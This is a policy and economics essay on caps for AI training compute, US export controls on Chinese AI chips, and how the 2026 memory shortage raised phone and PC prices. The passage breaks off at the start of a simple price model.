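The overhang is the capability that developers could quickly reach if someone lifted or broke the cap, and it usually grows the longer the cap stays in place.

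If compute grows fivefold a year and *g* is 3, effective compute grows nearly fourfold during a six-month pause in large training runs. Developers that spent the pause buying chips and testing methods could make their next run nearly four times as large in effective terms, and once it finished they would be close to where they would have been without the pause. The public would have had older models for a few more months, but researchers would have gained little or no time with the dangerous ones.

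OpenAI may have gone through something similar, though nobody had imposed a limit. If gw's account is correct, the company had two years of weak pretraining and then a sudden jump.

One reply is to let the cap rise slowly. The table shows how long it would take to make the progress that now takes 12 months, assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute and that the cap doesn't slow research:

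| Largest permitted training run | If *g* is 3 | If *g* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year, as now | 12 months | 12 months |
| Doubles every year | 18 months | 16 months |
| Stays the same | 30 months | 20 months |

Much of the progress would therefore continue even if the size of training runs were frozen. A cap that doubled every year would slow development less, but it would also leave a smaller overhang. If developers could otherwise increase their runs fivefold a year, then after three years they would be able to do a run 125 times larger than a frozen cap allowed, or about 16 times larger than the rising cap allowed.

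A smaller overhang makes the rules easier to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level, and anyone who breaks the limit gains a bigger advantage. At *g* = 3, a secret run 125 times above the cap would give the same gain as more than four years of improvement in methods. The government could also adjust how quickly the cap rose as it learned more about the danger.

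The other reply is to keep the limit for many years. felipecalerof argues that a five-year cap on research compute could reduce the overhang by making AI chips less profitable, since chipmakers improve their products partly through the experience and economies of scale that come with high demand. A government might also keep the limit until technical obstacles made larger training runs impractical, so that lifting it caused no sudden jump. felipecalerof isn't confident in these predictions, which depend on how chip buyers and manufacturers respond.

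A limit that lasts for decades can't rely on a fixed number of FLOP, even if algorithmic progress becomes very slow. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 3×10^23 after 20 years. That is below MIRI's cap, so its treaty would also have to restrict research.

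## What have chip export controls and the 2026 shortage shown?

No government has capped or taxed training compute, but developers have already had to cope with scarce chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, leaving Chinese developers with fewer, slower or more expensive ones. In 2026, demand for chips and memory exceeded supply worldwide. Both episodes provide evidence about how developers respond when compute is hard to get, although neither was an attempt to slow AI everywhere.

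### Four years of export controls

US rules issued in October 2022 required a license to sell China the fastest AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that calculated just as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The United States restricted the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024, the government also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips.

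Policy then became less consistent. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had to resume chip sales to get vital supply-chain materials from China, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue.

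Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the limits on shipments by renting restricted chips in data centers outside China. The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS (2026), then tightened the rules again to stop this. Since November 19, a supplier anywhere in the world has needed a license to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that rents significant computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

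Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 35% of peak speed, that many chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about six weeks, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take 12 years. The rule counts chips at linked data centers together, but a company might still be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

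Exporters also need licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick considers the risk of diversion unusually high there, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

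### The compute gap

China has far less AI compute than the United States. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye published an estimate for one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). Their employer, Epoch AI, bought satellite images of the site. They counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

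Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

National totals show a similar imbalance. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, at about seven to one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

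HBM is Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In September 2026, Huawei postponed worldwide sales of its AI chips because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

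Smuggling has made up some of the difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China ended up with more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That is enough power to run roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, with the combined computing power of about 690,000 H100s. Smugglers may therefore have supplied China with more compute than Huawei's main AI chip did.

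### The capability gap

Chinese models are only months behind in capability. The AI Futures Project put the gap at four to eight months in August 2026, and Wang estimated six to nine in November. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

These estimates are rough because they depend on which tests are used, and most compare only released models, although American companies have stronger unreleased ones. The lag has also changed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, and Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) described a shrinking gap in July 2026.

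A ninefold advantage in compute might seem enough to put the United States years ahead, but it doesn't, because compute and methods both improve so quickly. Suppose the leader has *m* times as much compute as the follower and both increase their compute *k*-fold a year. If both use the same methods, which again improve by a factor of *g* each year, the follower's lag in years is:

*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*k* × *g*)

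The table uses a conservative estimate of 3 for *g*. Parrack thinks a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which is a smaller ratio than the one between the two countries. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, while Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year.

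| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year | Lag if compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (leading developers) | 5.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 9-fold (whole countries) | 9.7 months | 11.5 months |

A lag of six to nine months is therefore about what you would expect from the gap in compute. If *g* were 10 and compute grew fivefold a year, the lags would be about four and seven months.

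### How Chinese developers keep up

Chinese developers can't use American methods immediately, as the formula assumes they can, but they learn many of them quickly. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's AI capabilities into those it develops itself and those it gets from the United States. Besides smuggled chips, the American sources include espionage, researchers who return from jobs in the United States, and training tasks bought from American suppliers. Chinese researchers can also use American models in their work.

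tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation (training on a better model's answers), which spares a developer much of the research that made the better model possible. In July 2026, Anthropic said Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic competes with those companies and was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had reasons to emphasize the problem. Outsiders still don't know how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

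Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. SemiAnalysis describes how they process many customers' requests together, so that a chip can load the model's parameters from memory once and use them for all the requests. They also use separate groups of chips to read a prompt and write the answer, because the two jobs strain the hardware in different ways. These techniques reduce the number of chips needed for inference, which leaves more for research. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the spread of efficient open models partly to limits on hardware.

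Domestic chips provide some of the missing compute, but they are harder to use because their software is unstable and poorly documented. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Developers who can't get Western chips can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. According to SemiAnalysis, using Huawei chips delayed training of a DeepSeek model in 2025, and DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. By December 2026, DeepSeek said newer Huawei chips were handling substantial traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

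A country also doesn't need the world's largest data center to train a very capable model. At 35% of peak speed, the chips at Horinger could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks. At 15%, which may be more realistic given Huawei's software, the run would take about three months. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

The compute gap has more effect on how much AI each country can use. Parrack points out that even if Chinese and American models were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, for research as well as other work. Parrack estimates that, at equal capability, having 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the compute advantage. The capability gap could therefore widen as AI takes over more of the research.

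### Did the controls fail?

Critics of the controls can point out that after four years China's best models are less than a year behind. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024) argued that trying to stifle China wouldn't stop its progress in the long run and that the United States should focus on its own progress. The controls have also given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and improve its software, which could eventually make them less dependent on American technology.

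Supporters reply that the gap would be smaller without the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By the formula above, if *k* is 5 and *g* is 3, tripling a Chinese developer's compute would shorten its lag by about five months, which is most of the current gap.

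The controls don't account for the whole difference in compute, because Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with free trade in chips, Chinese developers would probably have bought fewer than their American rivals.

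The evidence best supports the view that the controls slowed AI development in China but had little effect on which capabilities it could eventually reach. Unmet demand for Huawei's chips and large-scale smuggling both suggest that the controls left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have bought. This probably delayed them by months, but they were still not far behind the frontier.

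The next year may show how much of China's progress depended on American technology. The blogger Michael Parekh notes in *AI* (2026) that the government and the American AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. Enforcement may not last, though. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between. If enforcement holds and China's lag grows well beyond nine months, that would suggest Chinese developers had relied heavily on those three sources.

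### What happened when chips became scarce for everyone

The 2026 shortage affected American developers too. Memory makers couldn't keep up with demand from AI data centers, which raised the cost of AI chips and the price of phones and computers. AI chips rented at high prices for their age. The H100 rented for $2.35 an hour in March and $2.74 in October, but these rates cover different kinds of rental, so we can't tell from them exactly how much the price rose.

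The price of newer chips gives a clearer sign of scarcity. In April, the B200 rented for $3.68 an hour. Epoch AI considers it equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so an H100's worth of computing power cost about $1.47 an hour on B200s, while an H100 itself cost $2.35. Some customers may have preferred the H100 because their software already ran well on it, but many probably paid the higher price because they couldn't find enough B200s.

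Developers kept spending despite the shortage. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and their equipment. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

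### Why rising spending doesn't settle the question

AI developers' demand was the main reason prices rose, so the amount they bought and the price they paid went up together. This doesn't show that developers don't care about price or that a tax would have little effect.

Suppose developers want to rent 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, or 80,000 at $3. Their sales then grow so fast that they want twice as many chips at either price:

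| | Chips wanted at $2 an hour | Chips wanted at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before sales grow | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| After sales grow | 200,000 | 160,000 |

Cloud companies might at first rent out 100,000 chips at $2. If developers then want 200,000 at that price, but the companies can expand only to 160,000, competition among developers would push the price up to $3. An observer would see the price rise by half and the number of rented chips rise by 60%, even though the higher price reduced the number developers wanted to rent by a fifth.

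The observer can't see those missing 40,000 chips. To measure the effect of price, an economist would need a price change not caused by demand for AI, such as one from a new tax or a fire at a chip factory. The rise in memory costs doesn't qualify, because demand for AI chips caused most of it. Studying developers too small for their purchases to affect the price would help, especially those whose sales weren't growing.

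Long contracts also partly protected many developers from the shortage. A company that signed one in 2025 kept paying the old rate until the contract ended, even if new customers paid much more. Cloud companies can favor their largest customers when chips are scarce, so a small developer might have to wait for capacity however much it is willing to pay. An index of rental prices would not fully reflect either effect.

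Developers may have economized on compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fairly modest amounts of compute, and OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast while chips were scarce. High prices may have encouraged both companies to look for savings, but they had good reasons to improve their methods anyway.

The shortage shows that a moderate price rise doesn't stop AI development when developers' revenues and funding are growing quickly. A tax introduced in similar conditions could therefore raise a lot of money while training continued to grow. It could still leave developers with less compute than they would have used without it, but we can't tell from the 2026 data how much less.

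### Limits that apply to every leading developer

Chinese developers fell only a few months behind partly because they could copy the discoveries and better models that American developers, with far more compute, kept producing. A limit on every leading developer would leave no unrestricted rival to copy, so the same cut in compute might cause a longer delay than it did in China.

A universal limit might also slow research into better methods, but neither episode tested this. Export controls didn't restrict the largest research programs, and during the shortage the developers with the most money could outbid others for chips. The total number of chips continued to grow, and the shortage probably had more effect on who got them than on how many there were.

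Smuggling might be a smaller problem under a worldwide agreement. The smugglers of the past four years could get chips from an enormous legal supply outside China, and Chinese buyers had little reason to fear their own government. An agreement that limited chip production and had China's support would change both. But a secret cluster would be more valuable if everyone else were following the limits, so some governments and companies might try harder to hide one.

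The proposed limits are also much stricter than anything developers near the frontier have faced. Chinese companies have had perhaps a third to a ninth of their rivals' compute, and the world's supply kept growing during the 2026 shortage. MIRI's draft treaty would limit new training runs to about one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4.

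## Why has AI made phones and computers more expensive, and by how much?

The shortage that kept AI chips expensive in 2026 also raised consumer prices through DRAM, the working memory in every phone, computer and server. The contract price of ordinary DRAM rose about fivefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 50% more in 2027 than in 2025, although part of that increase comes from cheap phones disappearing from the market.

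### How data centers crowd out phones and laptops

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT earned most of the rest. All four companies make memory on wafers, thin discs of silicon, in clean rooms that keep dust off the circuits. Clean rooms take years to build, so for now a company that makes more of one kind of memory has to make less of another.

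The HBM beside an AI chip uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) attributes this figure to an executive at Micron, which makes both. Rabii (2026) gives the same ratio in *AI’s memory chip shortage is quietly taxing the entire economy*, though he runs a company developing a rival kind of memory. A factory that switches 15 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore loses 15% of its ordinary memory and gets only about a third as many gigabytes of HBM. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) describes this as a zero-sum game between Nvidia's AI chips and mid-range phones.

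By 2026, ordinary server memory had become at least as important as HBM. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports figures from Counterpoint Research, another firm that tracks the industry, showing that HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory in computers and servers, grew sixfold. Revenue from LPDDR, the low-power version in phones, grew almost fivefold.

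Counterpoint attributes much of this to AI agents. An agent that runs code and searches databases needs ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as AI chips, and each CPU needs DRAM. Data centers used to install one CPU for every four AI chips and now install one for every two. In Nvidia's newest system, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, which is nearly three times as much as in the previous generation and enough for about 125 high-end phones.

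Memory makers also have less reason to favor HBM than they once did. The latest generation is heading toward $4 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte), according to a Counterpoint analyst in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The wafer area used for one gigabit of HBM could instead produce three gigabits of ordinary DRAM, worth $5.70 at the average price of $1.90 per gigabit. The research firm TrendForce predicted in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025) that DDR5, the current standard for computers and servers, would be more profitable in 2026 than the HBM then in use. Phone and laptop makers now compete largely with companies that want ordinary memory for AI servers.

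Those companies reserve their memory well in advance. IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash, the storage that keeps files when a device is off (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Many agreements also cap the price. TrendForce estimates that these caps cover nearly half of the DRAM that companies buy, so other customers bear more of each increase. If the average price rose 20% but caps limited the increase to 5% on half of the volume, buyers of the other half would pay 35% more.

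Memory has become a large expense for data centers too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that it would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expected their total capital spending to rise 50% in 2027, which would leave about 9% less than in 2026 for everything else, including processors and buildings. That is hard to reconcile with the industry's plans for growth. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

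### Why memory makers don't build faster

A new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026), and takes years to plan and build. Counterpoint expects most of the important new memory factories to open in 2028.

Past gluts have made memory makers cautious. At the peak of the previous boom in 2018, server memory sold for about $1 per gigabit, but DRAM prices later fell to 20 to 30 cents. In 2023, after the pandemic boom in electronics ended, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all lost billions of dollars on memory. A company that orders a factory today will have to sell its output in 2028 or later, when demand from AI may have fallen and rivals may also have built too much.

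Flash may be the next example. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) reported in February that manufacturers were moving flash production lines to DRAM, which made flash scarcer. TrendForce now expects an oversupply of flash in 2027 and expects contract prices to fall from the second quarter.

Shortages are also very profitable for memory makers. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) projects that the three leading makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. A new factory would lower the price of the memory its owner already sells. Suppose a company with a third of the market adds 10% to the world's supply, and the price falls by 30%. The company sells 30% more memory, but its revenue falls by about 9%, and it still has to pay for the factory. A smaller maker such as CXMT has less existing income to lose,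 so it has more reason to expand.

### The price record

DRAM prices began climbing in spring 2025. Rojas reports that the price of a common 8-gigabit chip of DDR4, the older standard for PC memory, rose for 19 months in a row to $27.50 in October 2026. Some of the early increases happened because manufacturers were phasing out older products.

In September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. The company raised its forecast to 18–23% in October, and *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) raised it again to 45–50% in November.

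DRAM prices then nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast another large increase for the second quarter. By July, phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a smaller increase for the third quarter. The table also uses second-quarter revenue from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

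| Quarter | Rise in the contract price of ordinary DRAM | World DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | – | $41 billion |
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% (forecast) | about $54 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 93–98% | $97 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | $155 billion |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) | $193 billion |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | – |

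If the forecasts were right, the contract price in the third quarter of 2026 was between 5 and 5.7 times its level a year earlier. That is consistent with TechRadar's report that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory needs 16 of those chips, so the cost of its memory would have risen from $139 to $768.

Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) reports that shipments rose 4% from the previous quarter. News reports often set this quarterly figure beside the annual rise in revenue. TrendForce found that revenue rose 24.5% from the previous quarter, which, with the 4% rise in shipments, suggests that the average price rose about 20%.

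IDC had expected DRAM supply to grow 16% in 2026. If third-quarter shipments were also 16% higher than a year earlier, the average price must have risen about fourfold. That is less than the increase in contract prices for ordinary DRAM, probably because the average includes HBM and memory sold under price ceilings. The change in flash prices can be calculated more directly. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue rose about 400% from a year earlier on 14% more memory, so the price per gigabit was 4.4 times as high.

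Nearly all the extra revenue therefore came from higher prices. Factories can't produce much more memory at short notice. Phones and servers don't work without it, so most buyers cut their orders only slightly when the price goes up. The price therefore has to rise a long way before demand falls to match supply.

### What happened to phones and PCs

IDC's forecasts from December 2026 show how much these costs have affected consumers. Gangwar gives most of the figures, and 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) gives the 2026 total for phones. The average phone prices for 2025 and 2026 follow from IDC's percentages.

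| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Phone shipments in 2027 would be the lowest since 2012. IDC expects PC prices to rise 15.7% that year and every major phone brand to raise prices by 10–30%. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone shipments have already fallen 22%, to 255 million in the third quarter.

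Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025. IDC expects them to ship only 180 million in 2027, which would reduce these phones' share of the market from 42% to 19%. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average price rises when cheap phones disappear, even if every remaining phone costs the same as before.

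A rough calculation suggests that this effect is large. Suppose phones under $200 sold for $130 on average in 2025. The others must then have averaged about $690 for the overall average to be $455. If phones under $200 fell to 19% of the market and no phone changed in price, the average would rise to about $584, more than halfway to IDC's $682. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the phones that used to cost under $200 are still on sale at higher prices.

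Cheap phones are vulnerable because a gigabyte of memory costs roughly the same whatever phone it goes into. The next table uses average DRAM prices of 25 cents per gigabit before the boom and $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026. Phone makers' actual costs will differ.

| | $150 phone with 4 GB | $1,000 phone with 12 GB |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM cost before the boom | $8 | $24 |
| DRAM cost in late 2026 | $61 | $182 |
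| Increase as a share of the phone's price | 35% | 16% |

Flash storage adds to the increase. IDC estimated in December 2025 that DRAM and flash together made up 15–20% of the cost of a mid-range phone's components, and 10–15% for a high-end phone. If both then rose in price as much as ordinary DRAM did over the next three quarters, about 3.6-fold, they would make up 39–47% of the mid-range phone's component costs, and probably more in a cheaper phone.

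A manufacturer can raise a phone's price, put less memory in it or stop making it. IDC expected even the most expensive phones of 2026 to stay at 12 gigabytes of memory instead of moving to 16.

### Consoles, graphics cards and small computers

Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* lists many price increases from 2026. Microsoft raised the price of the Xbox Series X from $650 to $800, and Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 by $100 to $150. Nintendo also raised the price of the Switch 2. Apple raised the starting prices of MacBooks and iPads by $200 in June, and Amazon raised the price of its cheapest Echo speaker from $50 to $80.

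The price increases for the Xbox and PlayStation are about what you would expect from the rise in memory prices. Each console has 16 gigabytes of memory, which would have cost $32 at 25 cents per gigabit and $243 at $1.90. The $211 difference is more than either company added to the price.

Memory explains much less of the rise in graphics card prices. Nvidia's RTX 5090 used to sell for $2,000 and now regularly sells for nearly $5,000. Its 32 gigabytes of memory would cost less than $500 at the average DRAM price, so most of the increase must have come from a shortage of the cards themselves, which people also buy to run AI models. Memory makers have also moved capacity away from graphics memory. TrendForce noted in July that graphics memory prices were still rising even though demand had weakened.

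Small computers have become more expensive too. Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes cheap single-board computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 in December 2025 and to $205 two months later. AMD put a four-year-old gaming processor back on sale in June 2026, largely because it works with older, cheaper memory.

People who build or upgrade their own PCs also lost a major supplier. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and storage to consumers for 29 years, so it could supply more to its larger customers. Closing the brand didn't reduce the amount of memory Micron made.

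### Who is hit hardest

People in poorer countries are likely to lose the most, because so many of them buy phones under $200. For many, a phone is their only way to get online. IDC expects buyers in rich countries to spread the higher price over monthly payments, and buyers with less money to keep their old phones longer. It named Transsion, which sells mainly in Africa and South Asia, among the manufacturers most at risk because of their thin profit margins.

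Android phones, which include nearly all the cheap ones, account for about 90% of the decline in shipments that IDC expects between 2026 and 2027. IDC forecasts that Android shipments will fall 15.8% and iPhone shipments 2.8%. Shipments in China would fall 16.2%, more than the world average. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026) also lists India among the markets that the shortage is hurting.

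Large manufacturers can partly protect themselves. IDC reported in 2025 that Apple and Samsung could secure memory 12 to 24 months in advance. Even so, Samsung's mobile and network division made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar, while the company as a whole made a record operating profit of about $80 billion. Small PC makers have neither long contracts nor a memory business to offset losses, and IDC expects them to lose customers to larger brands.

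### Tariffs, stockpiling and other explanations

Tariffs can't explain most of the increase. American tariffs raise prices for American buyers, but DRAM contract prices have risen worldwide, and phone sales have fallen sharply in China as well. A tariff would have to be about 400% to raise prices fivefold by itself. Tariffs may have contributed to some American price rises before the worst of the shortage, such as Microsoft's increase in the price of the Xbox Series X from $500 to $650 during 2025, which many people blamed on tariffs.

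**Stockpiling** made the shortage more sudden. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that buyers were building up stocks of data center storage, and in July that PC makers had aggressively stocked up on drives during the first half of the year. But stockpiling mostly moves purchases earlier. Buyers with large stocks eventually order less, as PC makers have begun to do with storage drives, so stockpiling alone would be unlikely to keep prices rising for 19 months. It could make prices fall faster once buyers believe the shortage is ending.

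The **OpenAI memory agreements** that some people blame for higher prices are plans rather than orders. In October 2025, OpenAI announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply its Stargate data centers. According to the announcement, the two companies aimed to increase production to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which press reports put at about 40% of the world's output, but it didn't commit OpenAI to buy that many. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman met about 50 Samsung executives, but neither company reported a supply deal afterwards.

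The announcement may have had some effect, since TrendForce sharply raised its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 over the next two months. Other buyers may have rushed to secure memory when they heard how much OpenAI might want. But prices had been rising since the spring, and TrendForce attributed its higher forecasts to orders from cloud companies in general.

**Deliberate restraint** by memory makers is harder to rule out. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to conspiring to fix DRAM prices. In July 2026, TrendForce partly attributed rising prices for the DRAM used in televisions and similar products to "disciplined production cuts" by leading manufacturers. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to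 shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters.

TrendForce, by contrast, expects total DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers expand capacity. Both reports could be right if the cuts fall on particular customers, such as the companies that assemble memory kits for shops, while more memory goes to data centers. The evidence suggests manufacturers are moving production to their best-paying customers and expanding cautiously. Each company could profit from doing this without an agreement with its rivals.

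### When might prices ease?

Forecasters' dates differ by several years, partly because they are predicting different things. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the earliest dates.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | DRAM prices stabilize around the middle of 2027 | EconoTimes |
| TrendForce | DRAM prices may stop rising in the second half of 2027 | 金融界 |
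| Gartner | No real relief until late 2027 | Consumer Reports |
| IDC | Supply eases in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | 凤凰网 |
| Deloitte | No meaningful new factory capacity until 2029 or 2030 | Rojas |

Even if DRAM prices stabilized, they would remain very high. TrendForce expects the price of ordinary DRAM to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. At the end of 2027, it would cost 8–31% more than at the end of 2026 and roughly six to nine times as much as in the third quarter of 2025. Shoppers would notice any fall in DRAM prices only after a delay, because manufacturers would need time to sell devices that contain expensive memory.

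Sales may take even longer to recover. IDC expects phone shipments to grow by only 3.1% in 2028, to 982 million. Counterpoint is more optimistic and expects shipments to reach 81% of their 2025 level in 2027 and 86% in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

These forecasts could be badly wrong, as earlier ones were. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 had phone shipments falling by 5.2% and average prices rising by 6–8%. IDC now expects shipments to fall by 14.0% and prices to rise by 28.7%. Its forecasts have also been too pessimistic at times. In August 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a larger fall in shipments than IDC now expects. The biggest uncertainty is how much AI companies will spend, since they can cancel a planned data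 center much faster than a memory maker can build a factory.

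## Would limits on AI compute make consumer hardware cheaper?

Some limits on AI compute would make consumer hardware cheaper. A tax or moratorium that made AI companies buy less memory would leave more for phones and computers, and memory prices could fall sharply. A cap on training runs would free few chips, and developers would probably use those to serve customers. A limit on chip factories would make consumer devices more expensive along with AI chips. Even under the most favorable policy, shoppers would probably wait many months for lower prices.

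### A simple price model

Suppose AI uses half of the world's memory capacity and all other buyers share the rest. This is close to IDC's estimate that supply agreements and AI orders take about half. If a limit cuts AI's use by 20%, it frees a tenth of all capacity. The other buyers started with half, so that extra tenth gives them 20% more memory.

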